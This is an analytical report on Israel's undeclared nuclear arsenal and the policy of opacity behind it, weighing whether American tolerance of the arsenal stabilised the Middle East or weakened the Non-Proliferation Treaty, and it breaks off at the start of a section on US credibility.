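# Israel's nuclear opacity and its allies' tolerance of an undeclared arsenal

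## What Israel's nuclear opacity is and how much is known about the arsenal

Specialists count Israel among the nine states with nuclear weapons, and it is the only one whose government has never admitted to having them. It probably assembled its first weapons around 1967, using plutonium from a reactor near Dimona in the Negev desert. Every Israeli government since then has declined to confirm or deny that the weapons exist. This policy is called *amimut* in Hebrew and opacity in this report, though "nuclear ambiguity" is also a common term.

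Israel's main protector, the United States, has known about the programme for more than half a century. Tolerance here means that Washington neither penalises Israel for the weapons nor acknowledges them in public, under an unwritten understanding that President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached in 1969. Defenders of this policy credit it with preventing an open nuclear arms race in the Middle East, while critics say it damaged the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the 1968 agreement that most of the world relies on to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

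### The treaty Israel never joined

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China meet this definition. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, they keep the right to civilian nuclear energy, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

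The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks whether members without nuclear weapons are keeping their promise not to build them, through a system of accounting and inspection called safeguards. These members declare what nuclear material they have and where they keep it. Inspectors compare these declarations with their own measurements, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. They cannot stop a government from taking plutonium for a bomb, but they may notice in time for other governments to react. The agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as its benchmark for one weapon, a figure that allows for losses in manufacture.

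Israel, like India and Pakistan, has never been a party to the NPT, as Kile and Kristensen note in *Israeli nuclear forces*, so it did not violate the treaty by arming in secret, as a member would have. The IAEA also has no right to enter Dimona. Bar reports in *Satellite images reveal new reactor at Dimona nuclear research center* that when journalists asked the agency about construction there, it replied that Israel is not obliged to give it information about any nuclear site except a small research reactor at Soreq. Israel's arsenal is therefore undeclared in the full sense, since Israel has not admitted to it and no inspectorate has verified it.

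The 1967 cut-off in the Non-Proliferation Treaty also makes it hard for Israel to join later. Under the treaty's definition, Israel could join only as a state without nuclear weapons, so it would first have to give up its arsenal, as South Africa did before joining in 1991.

### From reactor fuel to warhead

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Most estimates of Israel's arsenal assume its weapons use plutonium, which takes four steps to turn into a weapon.

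1. A reactor runs on uranium, nearly all of it the isotope uranium-238. Some of those atoms absorb a neutron and decay over several days into plutonium-239. Dimona's reactor uses heavy water, which slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, so it can run on natural uranium that nobody has had to enrich.
2. Operators remove the used fuel early. If it stays in the reactor too long, plutonium-240 builds up, and that isotope makes a reliable bomb harder to design. The fuel then cools under water.
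3. Technicians working behind heavy shielding dissolve the fuel in acid and separate the plutonium chemically from everything else. This is reprocessing.
4. Weapon builders shape the plutonium metal into a core and surround it with explosives. The explosives squeeze the core inward until a runaway chain reaction starts.

A research reactor has many peaceful uses, but a concealed reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from the reactor's fuel, has very few, so it is strong evidence of a weapons programme. Dimona has both, and *New Work Underway at Israeli Nuclear Site* (Kim, 2021) identifies them as the source of the arsenal's plutonium. In December 1960, an American intelligence committee reported that the project included a reprocessing plant and was related to weapons (New York Times, June 2025).

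The reactor can also make tritium, a form of hydrogen that increases a warhead's yield when mixed with deuterium. Tritium decays at roughly 5 per cent a year, according to the Ynetnews article *New satellite images show accelerated construction at Dimona nuclear site*. A state whose warheads use tritium therefore needs a continuing supply even if it never builds another bomb, whereas its plutonium lasts for thousands of years.

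### How opacity works

In *Israel and the Bomb* (1998), the historian Avner Cohen defined nuclear opacity as a situation in which a state's leaders have not acknowledged its nuclear weapons, but the evidence for them is strong enough to affect how other countries behave. Opacity differs from secrecy because adversaries must believe the weapons exist to be deterred by them.

Cohen and the political scientist Benjamin Frankel had worked out the general pattern in 1990 and called it "opaque proliferation". The first five nuclear powers tested a bomb, announced it and built a public doctrine around it. Later nuclear states, they argued, tended not to. An opaque state carries out no acknowledged weapons test, denies or declines to confirm possession, makes no direct nuclear threats, publishes no doctrine, does not openly deploy nuclear weapons and keeps the subject out of domestic debate. Israel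 fits this description more closely than any other country. In Israel's case, a military censor and a foreign protector that stays silent about the arsenal also help maintain the opacity.

Israel has never announced a nuclear test, although specialists still argue over a flash that an American satellite recorded in 1979. Instead of declaring an arsenal, its governments repeat that Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. This non-introduction pledge depends on what "introduce" means. During arms-sale talks in 1968 and 1969, American officials understood the Israelis to mean that they could possess nuclear weapons so long as they did not test or deploy them. A commentary carried by the American Center for Democracy objects that, on any ordinary reading, a country with finished warheads for its own missiles has introduced nuclear weapons. The Stockholm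 International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) raises the possibility that Israel stores the nuclear cores apart from the missiles and aircraft, which may slightly strengthen the Israeli reading.

Israel's censor reviews what the country's press publishes about the arsenal. Journalists get around the restriction by citing "foreign sources", which lets Israeli newspapers print detailed accounts that have already appeared abroad. ynet's *A New Circular Structure at Dimona* (2026), a Hebrew article on the latest American estimate, says that its details come from the American publication and that the censor approved them. Several outlets ran the same story within a day or so of each other, about two weeks after the estimate appeared. Israelinfo, in *Israel Boasts of Dozens of Nuclear Warheads*, took this as a sign that somebody in authority wanted the numbers published. That may be right, but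 the timing would look the same if the censor had simply cleared the story for every outlet at once. People with inside knowledge face much harsher penalties than censorship if they disclose it. The former Dimona technician Mordechai Vanunu served 18 years in prison for talking to a British newspaper.

The United States does not press Israel to join the NPT. Every president since Bill Clinton has reportedly signed a letter assuring Israel that arms control efforts would not target it, according to the anti-nuclear site Beyond Nuclear International (2024). Kristensen and Korda (2022) note that other Western governments usually leave Israel out when they list the nuclear-armed states. American officials who have spoken plainly about the arsenal have mostly done so after leaving office. SIPRI cites a 2012 interview with former president Jimmy Carter and a private email, leaked in 2016, in which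 former secretary of state Colin Powell wrote that Israel had 200 weapons.

Israeli leaders have departed from the policy of opacity too. In December 2006 Prime Minister Ehud Olmert, complaining to a German television channel about Iran's nuclear ambitions, named Israel alongside America, France and Russia. His office then insisted that he had confirmed nothing. In November 2023 the heritage minister, Amichai Eliyahu, said in a radio interview that dropping a nuclear bomb on Gaza was one of the options, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu suspended him from cabinet meetings.

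Netanyahu hinted playfully at the reactor in a speech in the town of Dimona on 14 July 2026. He mentioned Moshe Edri, the head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, and said he had just visited him nearby, at "the textile factory". Israelis have long used that phrase as a euphemism for the reactor site. It comes from a cover story that officials told American diplomats around 1960. NEWSru.co.il noted in *Netanyahu, in Dimona, Threatened Iran and Hinted at Visiting the Reactor* (2026) that he never used the words "reactor" or "nuclear centre". In the same speech he warned Iran that Israel's response to another attack would be far more powerful than the last. He made no nuclear threat, but an Iranian listener could have inferred one from the location.

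None of these episodes ended the policy. Opacity can survive hints as long as no Israeli government officially confirms them. Official confirmation would oblige other governments to respond.

### Where the figure of 90 warheads comes from

The most widely cited estimate comes from the Nuclear Notebook, a series in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In its November 2026 edition, Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists put the arsenal at about 90 warheads, the same as in 2021. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026) estimates that there are 12,187 warheads worldwide, so Israel's share is under 1 per cent.

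The calculation begins with plutonium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that Israel had accumulated 800 to 1,000 kilograms by early 2025. That would be enough for 160 warheads (800 kilograms at 5 kilograms each) to 250 warheads (1,000 kilograms at 4 kilograms each). Israel National News (2026) reports this range, citing the Notebook, in *Study: Israel has some 90 nuclear warheads*.

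Other analysts have made the same calculation with different inputs. RECNA (2021), a nuclear abolition research centre at Nagasaki University, included 300 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in the stock. NewsNation's *As it attacks Iran's nuclear program, Israel maintains ambiguity about its own* cites a higher plutonium figure from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation.

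| Estimate | Plutonium (kg) | Plutonium per warhead (kg) | Possible warheads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panel's stock, as the 2026 Notebook uses it | 800–1,000 | 4–5 | 160–250 |
| RECNA, ordinary designs (with uranium) | 980 | 4–6 | 180–270 |
| RECNA, advanced designs (with uranium) | 980 | 2–4 | 262–515 |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | up to 1,110 | 4 (implied) | 277 |

Estimates of Israel's plutonium stock differ by less than half, but estimates of the plutonium in each warhead differ by a factor of three. The amount per warhead depends on how good Israel's designs are, which outsiders know little about. The stock estimates are also reconstructions, and Kile and Kristensen found little public information on the reactor's power or operating history. *Israel's Nuclear Inventory* (2025), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, still cites a 1980 study for Congress that put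 production at 9 to 10 kilograms a year.

All of these totals are upper limits. Kristensen and Knight-Boyle keep their estimate at 90 warheads because, in their view, the size of a country's plutonium stock is not enough to determine how many warheads it has made. They think Israel probably holds some of the plutonium as a strategic reserve, and that its military requirements and number of delivery systems also limit the arsenal. At 4 to 5 kilograms each, 90 warheads would contain 360 to 450 kilograms, leaving at least 350 kilograms of the estimated stock unused.

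Accounting for delivery systems lowers the estimate. A RECNA table, *Israeli nuclear weapons capability* (2021), divides the 90 weapons into 50 warheads for land-based Jericho missiles, 30 bombs for aircraft and about 10 warheads for cruise missiles on submarines. An earlier SIPRI figure of about 80, which the Carnegie Endowment (2020) quotes, includes the same 50 missile warheads and 30 bombs but no submarine weapons.

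The evidence for the three delivery systems is uneven. Kristensen and Knight-Boyle estimate that Israel has up to 50 Jericho missiles and 25 to 50 mobile launchers. The newest version, Jericho III, has a range of more than 4,000 kilometres, enough to reach all of Iran. They regard the F-16I and F-15I as the aircraft likely to carry nuclear weapons. The submarines' nuclear role is the least certain. Israel operates six submarines of the German-built Dolphin class, and some analysts infer that it has a nuclear cruise missile for them, partly from the unusual diameter of their torpedo tubes.

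So 90 is a judgement about how many warheads Israel would want for the launchers that outsiders can identify. It is a reasonable estimate, but it looks better corroborated than it is. Kristensen has co-written both the Notebook and SIPRI's estimates, and RECNA draws on his work, so the three sources amount to roughly one opinion. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads decades of steady estimates as evidence of a posture limited to deterrence, but estimates would also hold steady if analysts had learned nothing new. An arsenal twice as large would fit the plutonium figures, although the specialists cited by NewsNation, who give a range of 80 to 200, consider the lower end more likely.

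Satellite images since 2021 have shown that Dimona is undergoing its largest construction project in decades, with a deep multistorey excavation and access tunnels near the reactor. Nobody outside the programme can yet say what it is for. In September 2025 the Associated Press showed images to seven experts. According to the Arms Control Association, all seven connected the work to nuclear weapons, and three judged that it was a new heavy-water reactor. Bar's headline presented a new reactor as fact, but Jeffrey Lewis, one of the experts, called the judgement "circumstantial".

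Kristensen and Knight-Boyle find no evidence so far that the circular structure shown in images from 2026 is a second reactor, although its width, about the same as the existing reactor's, seems to support that reading. They suggest that the work may be meant to extend the life of the existing reactor, which is more than sixty years old and which Israeli officials want to run until 2040. Even a new reactor would not necessarily mean a larger arsenal, since Israel may want it mainly for tritium. An inspector could probably determine the structure's purpose quickly, but Israel has no obligation to let one in.

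### Timeline

- **1958:** Israel begins building the Dimona complex.
- **December 1960:** An American intelligence committee reports that Dimona includes a plutonium reprocessing plant.
- **1967–68:** Israel probably assembles its first nuclear weapons.
- **July 1968:** The NPT opens for signature, and Israel stays out.
- **September 1969:** Nixon and Meir reach their unwritten understanding.
- **September 1979:** An American satellite records a flash over the southern oceans that some specialists attribute to an Israeli test.
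- **June 1981:** Israeli aircraft destroy Iraq's Osirak reactor.
- **October 1986:** The *Sunday Times* of London publishes Vanunu's account of Dimona.
- **May 1995:** NPT members extend the treaty indefinitely and call for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.
- **November 2026:** Kristensen and Knight-Boyle again estimate about 90 warheads, and Israel again neither confirms nor denies having any.

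## The case that tolerated opacity kept the region and the treaty stable

Defenders of opacity argue that announcing the arsenal would have been more dangerous than leaving it an open secret, because Arab governments, the Soviet Union and the members of the new Non-Proliferation Treaty would all have had to react.

Israelis first made this argument to one another. *Israel's NC3 Profile* (Cohen, 2019) describes a small closed meeting that Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion held in the summer of 1962 on the future of the nuclear project. Shimon Peres, the defence official who ran the project, wanted to move the army towards nuclear deterrence, while the politicians Yigal Allon and Israel Galili wanted a conventional army. Ben-Gurion let work on the nuclear infrastructure continue but refused it extra money and authorised a new armoured brigade instead.

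People who opposed an open nuclear posture feared that Israel's monopoly could not last. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Avner Cohen's Interview*, recorded in 2018, the historian explained that they thought a nuclear balance would be bad for a small country, which a single bomb on Tel Aviv could destroy. They therefore wanted Israel to stay ahead technically while giving its neighbours as little reason as possible to seek nuclear weapons. Peres supplied the wording of the non-introduction pledge, which he recalled using in 1963 to answer a question from President John F. Kennedy. Williams (2003), reporting for Reuters, described the policy that grew from this answer as a way to frighten more numerous enemies while reassuring everyone else.

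Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, took a similar view in a July 1969 memorandum to Nixon, since declassified. He wrote that Washington would ideally like to stop Israel from having the bomb, but that its minimum aim might be to keep Israeli possession from becoming an established international fact. He thought public knowledge was almost as dangerous as possession, because Moscow might respond by offering the Arabs a nuclear guarantee. He still held this view after the 1973 war, when he told congressional leaders that the Soviets would counter any Israeli brandishing of nuclear weapons, according to minutes cited by Colby, Cohen and colleagues (2013) in *The Israeli “Nuclear Alert” of 1973*.

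Matthew Kroenig, a nuclear strategist at Georgetown University, argued in CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026) that if Israel announced its arsenal, other countries in the region might face more pressure to follow. He also argued that a runaway arms race there would be bad for American policy.

### The argument in four steps

**An openly declared Israeli bomb would have forced Arab governments to respond, which silence let them avoid.** This claim is counterfactual, but some evidence supports the mechanism. India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan, which had kept its own capability undeclared, tested on 28 May. Egypt had no weapon to test in 1969, so it could not have responded to an Israeli announcement as quickly, but the announcement could have prompted it to start a weapons programme. In 1976 the press reported that Defence Minister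 Moshe Dayan had proposed a nuclear demonstration during the 1973 war. *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair* (Raz, 2014) cites a 1976 report that the publicity strengthened the position of Egyptians who wanted a bomb.

However, *Tempting Fate* (Avey 2019) notes that both Gamal Abdel Nasser and his successor as Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, publicly acknowledged Israel's nuclear weapons. At most, then, Israel's silence spared Arab leaders a formal challenge. Louis René Beres, a strategist who wants Israel to disclose more, rejects even this benefit. He argues in *Creating Israel's National Security Strategy* (2026) that disclosure would not make new enemies seek the bomb, because states do what they think their survival requires. His argument does not settle whether neighbours armed in response to Dimona.

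**An Israeli announcement might have kept the NPT from taking effect.** The treaty came into force only in March 1970. West Germany signed in November 1969 and Japan in February 1970, and either might have hesitated if Israel had just declared itself the sixth nuclear power. The nearest comparison is India's first nuclear explosion, in May 1974. West Germany and Japan still ratified the treaty afterward, but it was already in force by then, and a similar shock in 1969 could have done more damage.

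**Israel accepted restraints that an acknowledged power would have dropped.** The restraints on testing and deployment are fairly well documented, and Cohen's history also describes a long-standing separation between nuclear components and the military units that would deliver them. Israel also privately promised Washington not to use American-supplied aircraft for nuclear missions. That promise may not have lasted, since Kristensen and Knight-Boyle now regard two American-built fighters as the likely carriers. It is harder to show that opacity caused the restraint, because Ben-Gurion chose to keep the army conventional seven years before the understanding with Nixon.

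**Washington kept influence over Israel.** In October 1973, Israel kept a promise to Kissinger not to strike first, even after learning that an attack was imminent, which is good evidence of that influence. But Washington had sources of leverage other than its tolerance of the arsenal, including military loans, which Avey records rising from $30 million in 1970 to $300 million a year in 1972 and 1973. Tolerance helped protect that relationship, because an acknowledged bomb would have made the arms sales harder to defend. It did not give Washington control of the arsenal, which by Avey's estimates grew from 8 warheads in 1970 to 29 in 1979.

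### Does an unacknowledged arsenal deter?

Israel's defenders also need to show that an undeclared arsenal can deter. The political scientist Zeev Maoz made the best-known case against this in a 2003 *International Security* article, "The Mixed Blessing of Israel's Nuclear Policy". He argued that the arsenal had not prevented Arab attacks, and that Israel's conventional strength explained the limits of those attacks better than its nuclear weapons did.

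Maoz proposed that Israel disband the programme and join Arab states in a nuclear-weapon-free zone. According to a rebuttal in The Jewish Press (2004), he ignored Arab calls for Israel's destruction and Iran's pursuit of nuclear weapons inside the NPT. Beres and Maoz then debated the proposal in "Correspondence" (*International Security*, 2004). The rebuttal is a serious objection to disarming, but it does not show that the bomb has deterred anyone. The wars themselves are better evidence of whether it has.

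### 1967

In late May 1967, during the crisis with Egypt, Israeli technicians assembled two or possibly three improvised nuclear devices. They were too crude to mount on a missile or aircraft. Colonel Yitzhak Ya'akov drew up a plan, codenamed Shimshon, to carry one by helicopter to an empty part of the eastern Sinai and explode it there if Israel faced destruction. According to Raz, Peres proposed a nuclear test on 1 June to prevent the war, but his colleagues did not take it up. Israel attacked on 5 June and won in six days with conventional forces.

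Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to Galili, later cited the 1967 war as proof that nuclear weapons did not deter, since the Arabs already believed that Israel had them. The war is weak evidence for this, because Israel fired first and its devices were secret and only days old. It does support the narrower part of Maoz's argument, that Israel's conventional forces could defeat its neighbours without nuclear weapons.

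### 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, when it had perhaps 15 nuclear warheads. Egyptian leaders knew about the arsenal, which Sadat's national security adviser had raised with Nixon and Kissinger earlier that year. The arsenal therefore failed to prevent a major war, and the argument that it deterred Egypt and Syria has to rest on how limited their attack was.

Egypt planned to seize a strip six to ten miles deep on the east bank of the Suez Canal, and Syria aimed to retake the Golan Heights, both territory that Israel had captured in 1967. The Jewish Virtual Library notes that people often credit the undeclared arsenal with helping to limit the Arab advance. The most direct support is that Sadat reportedly told Ezer Weizman, Israel's defence minister, in 1977 that he had never intended to go deeper into Sinai because "he knew what Israel had". This is weak evidence,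 because the account comes from Weizman and Sadat had just begun courting Israel.

Maoz's explanation fits the Egyptian planning better. Before the war, Egyptian commanders judged that Israeli tanks and aircraft would destroy their forces in the open desert. Israel was spending almost three times as much per soldier. Sadat also had little need to take land, since he wanted the war to push the United States into forcing a settlement. He told Soviet officials in 1971 that he needed only "ten centimeters" east of the canal. When he did order a further advance in mid-October, Israeli armour and aircraft beat it back. In *Israel's Nuclear Dilemma*, the Israeli strategist Yair Evron likewise concludes that the arsenal did not influence Arab military policy, except Iraq's.

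Avey argues that a conventionally weak state can fight a nuclear-armed one because its attack does not threaten the stronger state's survival, so the nuclear power has little to gain from using the bomb. Early in the war, Sadat sent Kissinger a message that Egypt would not widen the confrontation. Sadat's adviser later explained that the aim was to protect Egypt's crowded cities and economic interests. That precaution would make sense against either nuclear attack or conventional bombing. Colby and colleagues think Israel's arsenal probably played some role in limiting Sadat's aims, though he likely paid it little attention in planning. Egypt's security archives for the period remain closed.

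Syria is the more interesting case, because its troops came within a few kilometres of Israeli towns on 7 October 1973 and then stopped. Fear of Israel's nuclear weapons could explain this, but so could the Syrian units' heavy casualties, fuel shortages and orders not to go beyond their objectives without permission.

#### The reported nuclear alert

Dayan returned from the front on 7 October convinced that Israel might be facing destruction. According to Azaryahu, he asked Prime Minister Golda Meir to authorise preparations for a nuclear demonstration, in case Israel needed one quickly. Allon and Galili objected, and Meir refused. Azaryahu was not in the room and heard the story from Galili. In *Israel, Nuclear Weapons and the 1973 Yom Kippur War*, Cohen (2013), who recorded Azaryahu's account when Azaryahu was 91, accepts its core but found mistakes in the surrounding detail. Notes by General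 Haim Bar-Lev partly support the account, recording that Meir told him Dayan had spoken of using unconventional weapons as a last resort.

Accounts differ on whether Israel put its nuclear forces on alert. William Quandt, then on the US National Security Council staff, remembered intelligence that Israel had readied its Jericho missiles in the first days of the war. Colby and colleagues concluded that Israel probably did take some such steps, as a precaution and without meaning to signal to anyone. *Multipolar Nuclear Dynamics in the Middle East* (2008) contends that Washington mistook an operational check for a nuclear alert. Raz doubts that even an operational check happened so early. He thinks Quandt was recalling a later episode, around 17 October, when Israel deployed a Jericho battery without camouflage after the discovery of Soviet Scud missiles in Egypt.

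Raz's doubts are reasonable, since Kissinger and his deputy said they had not heard of any such alert. Even if the alert happened, it came too late to limit the Arab war plans, and Egypt and Syria probably could not have detected it.

Meir's refusal supports the stabilisation argument better than the alert does. Colby and colleagues point out that a demonstration would have broken the non-introduction pledge on which American tolerance depended, and Cohen thinks it would have set off an arms race at once. Both were strong reasons for restraint, but by Azaryahu's account Allon and Galili gave Meir a simpler one, that Israel could win with the forces it had.

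### 1991

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired about 40 Scud missiles at Israel, all with conventional warheads, although it also had chemical ones. Defenders of nuclear deterrence count this as its clearest success, and Iraq is the one exception Evron allows. Iraqi officials later told United Nations inspectors that commanders had authority to launch chemical and biological warheads if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad. This suggests that Saddam Hussein was holding those warheads back in case of a nuclear attack, which he thought possible.

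Maoz treats the missile attacks on Israeli cities as evidence against the arsenal's value as a deterrent. Saddam wanted to draw Israel into the war and break up the American-led coalition, and nuclear weapons did not dissuade him from trying. Israel's conventional strength does not explain very well why Iraq held back its chemical warheads, though, because Israel stayed out of the fighting at Washington's request. American threats are a stronger explanation. President George H. W. Bush had warned Saddam of terrible consequences if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, and he had a large army nearby. Iraq's chemical warheads were also crude and may not have worked well. The Israeli arsenal plausibly contributed to Iraqi restraint, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the American threat.

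### Iran, 2024 to 2026

Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024 and nearly 200 ballistic missiles that October. It fired several hundred more in June 2025, after Israel attacked its nuclear sites, and the two countries fought again in 2026. Iran has struck the area around Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, so it does not seem to expect a nuclear reply to a conventional attack.

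A believer in nuclear deterrence can answer that Iran kept its attacks well short of threatening Israel's survival. But Iran had no nuclear weapons and no shared border to invade across, so it may have been unable to do more. Israeli air defences also reduced the damage. These facts support Maoz's explanation of why the attacks had limited effects, but not of why they happened, since Israel's conventional superiority also failed to prevent them.

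Beres argues that Iran kept firing because opacity prevents Israel from making graded nuclear threats. He recommends "selective nuclear disclosure", in which Israel would reveal enough about its forces and doctrine to make such threats believable. But non-nuclear states have also attacked countries with acknowledged arsenals. Chinese troops attacked American forces in Korea in 1950, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Avey cites a list of sixteen wars between nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states from 1945 to 2010, compared with nineteen in which neither side had nuclear weapons. These totals do not measure how many wars nuclear weapons prevented, but they give little reason to think that Iran would have held its fire if Israel had acknowledged its arsenal.

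## The case that tolerated opacity damaged the treaty

Critics of American tolerance argue that it weakened the NPT, because Washington demanded compliance from other countries while sparing Israel. Many governments share this complaint. In 2025, 145 states voted for a United Nations resolution calling on Israel to give up nuclear weapons and join the treaty, with 6 against and 30 abstaining (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026).

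The critics differ in what they want. Egypt and the other Arab states want Israel to join the treaty as a state without nuclear weapons and open all its nuclear sites to the IAEA. The Non-Aligned Movement (2025), a bloc of 120 mostly developing countries, supports that demand. The Non-Aligned Movement (2018) also called the arsenal a serious and continuing threat to Israel's neighbours. Iran wants other governments to force Israel to disarm, and to cut off all nuclear cooperation with it until it does.

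American critics focus mostly on their own government. Gilinsky, a physicist who served on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, argues that Israel may say what it likes about its weapons, but that the Cold War reasons for American silence disappeared decades ago. Burr, Lawless and Sokolski (2024), in *Israel has nukes. It’s time to admit it*, concede that fear of the Soviet response, which Kissinger shared, may have justified silence in the late 1960s and 1970s. A reader can therefore accept Kissinger's reasoning and still think that the policy no longer serves its purpose.

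These critics claim that the treaty's burdens are unequal, that Israel's example encourages imitators, that resentment makes members refuse stronger rules, and that silence about Israel's arsenal has made the United States a worse enforcer. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

### Unequal treatment

Egypt accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, while Israel keeps inspectors out of Dimona. In its statement to the 2026 review conference, where NPT members periodically assess the treaty, Egypt complained that some countries outside the treaty face no comparable restrictions. It warned that nuclear cooperation with non-members makes members doubt whether full compliance is worthwhile. Nabil Fahmy, an Egyptian diplomat then about to lead the Arab League, told Nosenko (2026), in *The Middle East and the NPT*, that the region needs equal security and the same rules for everybody.

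Iran makes a harsher version of this complaint. In *Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi* (2026), Iran's ambassador accused the United States of joining a nuclear-armed non-member of the treaty in two wars against a member, and of bombing facilities under IAEA safeguards. An Iranian official quoted by Nuclear Engineering International asked what safeguards are worth if other countries can bomb inspected sites with impunity. The question is fair, but the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations the day before Israel's first strikes in June 2025.

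Comparing Israel with other countries outside the NPT is a better test of American favouritism than comparing it with Egypt, which has obligations as a member of the treaty that Israel does not. Congress passed two amendments in the 1970s to cut off aid to countries that traded in enrichment or reprocessing technology without adequate safeguards. Senator Stuart Symington, who wrote one of them, said that a country seeking a nuclear weapons option could not expect American help in paying for it. The Intercept (2021) argues that all American aid to Israel may be illegal under these amendments.

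The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme, but never cut off aid to Israel. Part of the difference is legal, since the reprocessing amendment covers transfers after August 1977 and Israel had its plant years earlier. But Washington resumed aid to Pakistan in 1981, when it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and stopped it again in 1990, after those forces had left. This history supports the critics' view that American penalties depended on a country's usefulness, though Israel was not the only country to benefit.

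Staying outside the treaty does restrict Israel's access to civilian nuclear trade. The main nuclear exporters agreed in 1992 not to sell reactors or fuel to countries such as Israel that keep some facilities outside safeguards. They exempted India in 2008, but not Israel. Egypt, meanwhile, is building a nuclear power station with Russian reactors. Egypt's complaint about cooperation with non-members therefore fits India better than Israel.

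#### The reply that Israel broke no promise

Israel's defenders reply that a treaty binds only states that consent to it, so Israel, as a non-member, broke no promise by building nuclear weapons. Iran did promise not to build them. Even the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Nuclear Double Standards in the Middle East*, which criticises Western support for Israel's position, notes this difference.

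As a defence of Israel under the treaty, this is correct. Arab governments answer that Security Council Resolution 487, adopted after the 1981 attack on Osirak, called on Israel to place its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. In a 2019 working paper, the Arab states treated this as an obligation to be met without preconditions or negotiations. They probably overstate the resolution's force, because "calls upon" usually expresses a request, and the Council did not invoke Chapter VII, the part of the United Nations Charter used for enforcement.

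The critics have a stronger case against the United States, which did sign the treaty. Article I forbids the recognised nuclear powers to assist, encourage or induce other countries to make nuclear weapons. Silence about weapons that Israel had already built is hard to call encouragement. But the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored the 1995 resolution on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, which was part of the bargain for extending the treaty indefinitely. Fahmy says they have never pursued the zone seriously. If he is right, they neglected a political commitment to other members, and Israel's absence from the treaty does not excuse them.

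### Whether other countries learn from Israel

The treatment of Israel may also have taught other governments that a country can keep an undeclared bomb if it has a powerful ally. At the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, Iran (2026) accused the United States and Israel of signalling that a country can stay outside the treaty and continue secret weapons work under the protection of others. Fahmy similarly thinks that tolerated exceptions teach governments they can get away with breaking the rules. Burr and colleagues suggest that American pretence about Israel's arsenal makes it easier for Iran, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Turkey, South Korea, Japan and others to pursue weapons.

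Tolerance of Israel's arsenal damaged the treaty by example only if some government wanted the bomb, expected a protector to tolerate it, and formed that expectation partly by watching Israel. The best evidence would be internal records in which officials cited how Israel had been treated. A pattern of protected countries quietly building weapons would be weaker evidence, since they could have come to expect tolerance without Israel's example.

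Pakistan in the 1980s comes closest to the pattern. It built an undeclared nuclear capability while the United States kept sending aid because it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. But Pakistan began its programme after losing a war to India in 1971, and its rivalry with India is enough to explain why it continued.

South Korea and Taiwan don't fit the critics' argument well. Both depended on American protection and worked secretly towards nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but Washington pressed them to stop. An official in Seoul could reasonably have concluded that the United States, South Korea's powerful ally, was the main obstacle to getting a bomb. Richard Lawless, who wrote the 2024 article with Burr and Sokolski, helped end the South Korean effort as a CIA officer.

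Defenders also point to how many countries joined the NPT. Hanson (2026) calls the treaty "remarkably successful" and counts 191 members, with four countries outside. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in 2003, and it did so without American tolerance.

The membership figure overstates the treaty's appeal, because most of those countries had neither the means nor the desire to build a bomb. Countries that had a real choice are better evidence. South Africa gave up its weapons to join, and Argentina followed in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. All three joined long after Israel's arsenal had become an open secret, so Israel's example evidently did not keep them out.

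This record cannot rule out future imitators. Iranian politicians debated leaving the treaty in 2026, but the lawmaker quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (2026) cited the American and Israeli strikes as the occasion. Iran has no protector like Israel's, so if it left and built a bomb, it would follow North Korea's path more closely than Israel's. A better test would be an American ally, such as South Korea, seeking quiet permission to build a bomb, which Washington refused it in the 1970s.

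### Refusing stronger rules

Critics also warn that resentment over Israel makes other members unwilling to accept tighter inspections. The usual example is the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access, including to undeclared sites. At the United Nations conference on the Middle East zone, which Israel does not attend, many delegations stressed that countries were free to refuse the protocol. Egypt has long refused it, and in its 2026 statement it rejected any safeguards conditions beyond those in the treaty and any parallel monitoring system.

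An Egyptian government would have trouble explaining at home why it should accept more inspectors while Israel admits none to Dimona. But a government can also use Israel as an excuse for refusing inspections it opposes because of their cost, concerns about sovereignty, or a wish to keep its nuclear options open. The grievance over Israel explains a refusal only if the government would otherwise have accepted stronger rules.

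Nobody can observe that directly while Israel keeps its arsenal. The nearest substitute is to compare countries that hold this grievance with similar countries that don't. Brazil and Argentina also resisted the Additional Protocol for decades, while the United Arab Emirates accepted it despite sharing the Arab position on the zone. In one speech to NPT members, the UAE (2025) pressed Iran to answer inspectors' questions and regretted the lack of progress on the zone.

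Resentment has other causes too. Egypt's statement devotes more space to the five recognised nuclear powers' failure to disarm than to Israel. Hanson also emphasises the treaty's built-in inequality and the anger that many countries, especially in the Global South, feel towards those five powers. Some members may well be refusing stronger rules out of resentment that is not mainly about Israel.

### A less credible enforcer

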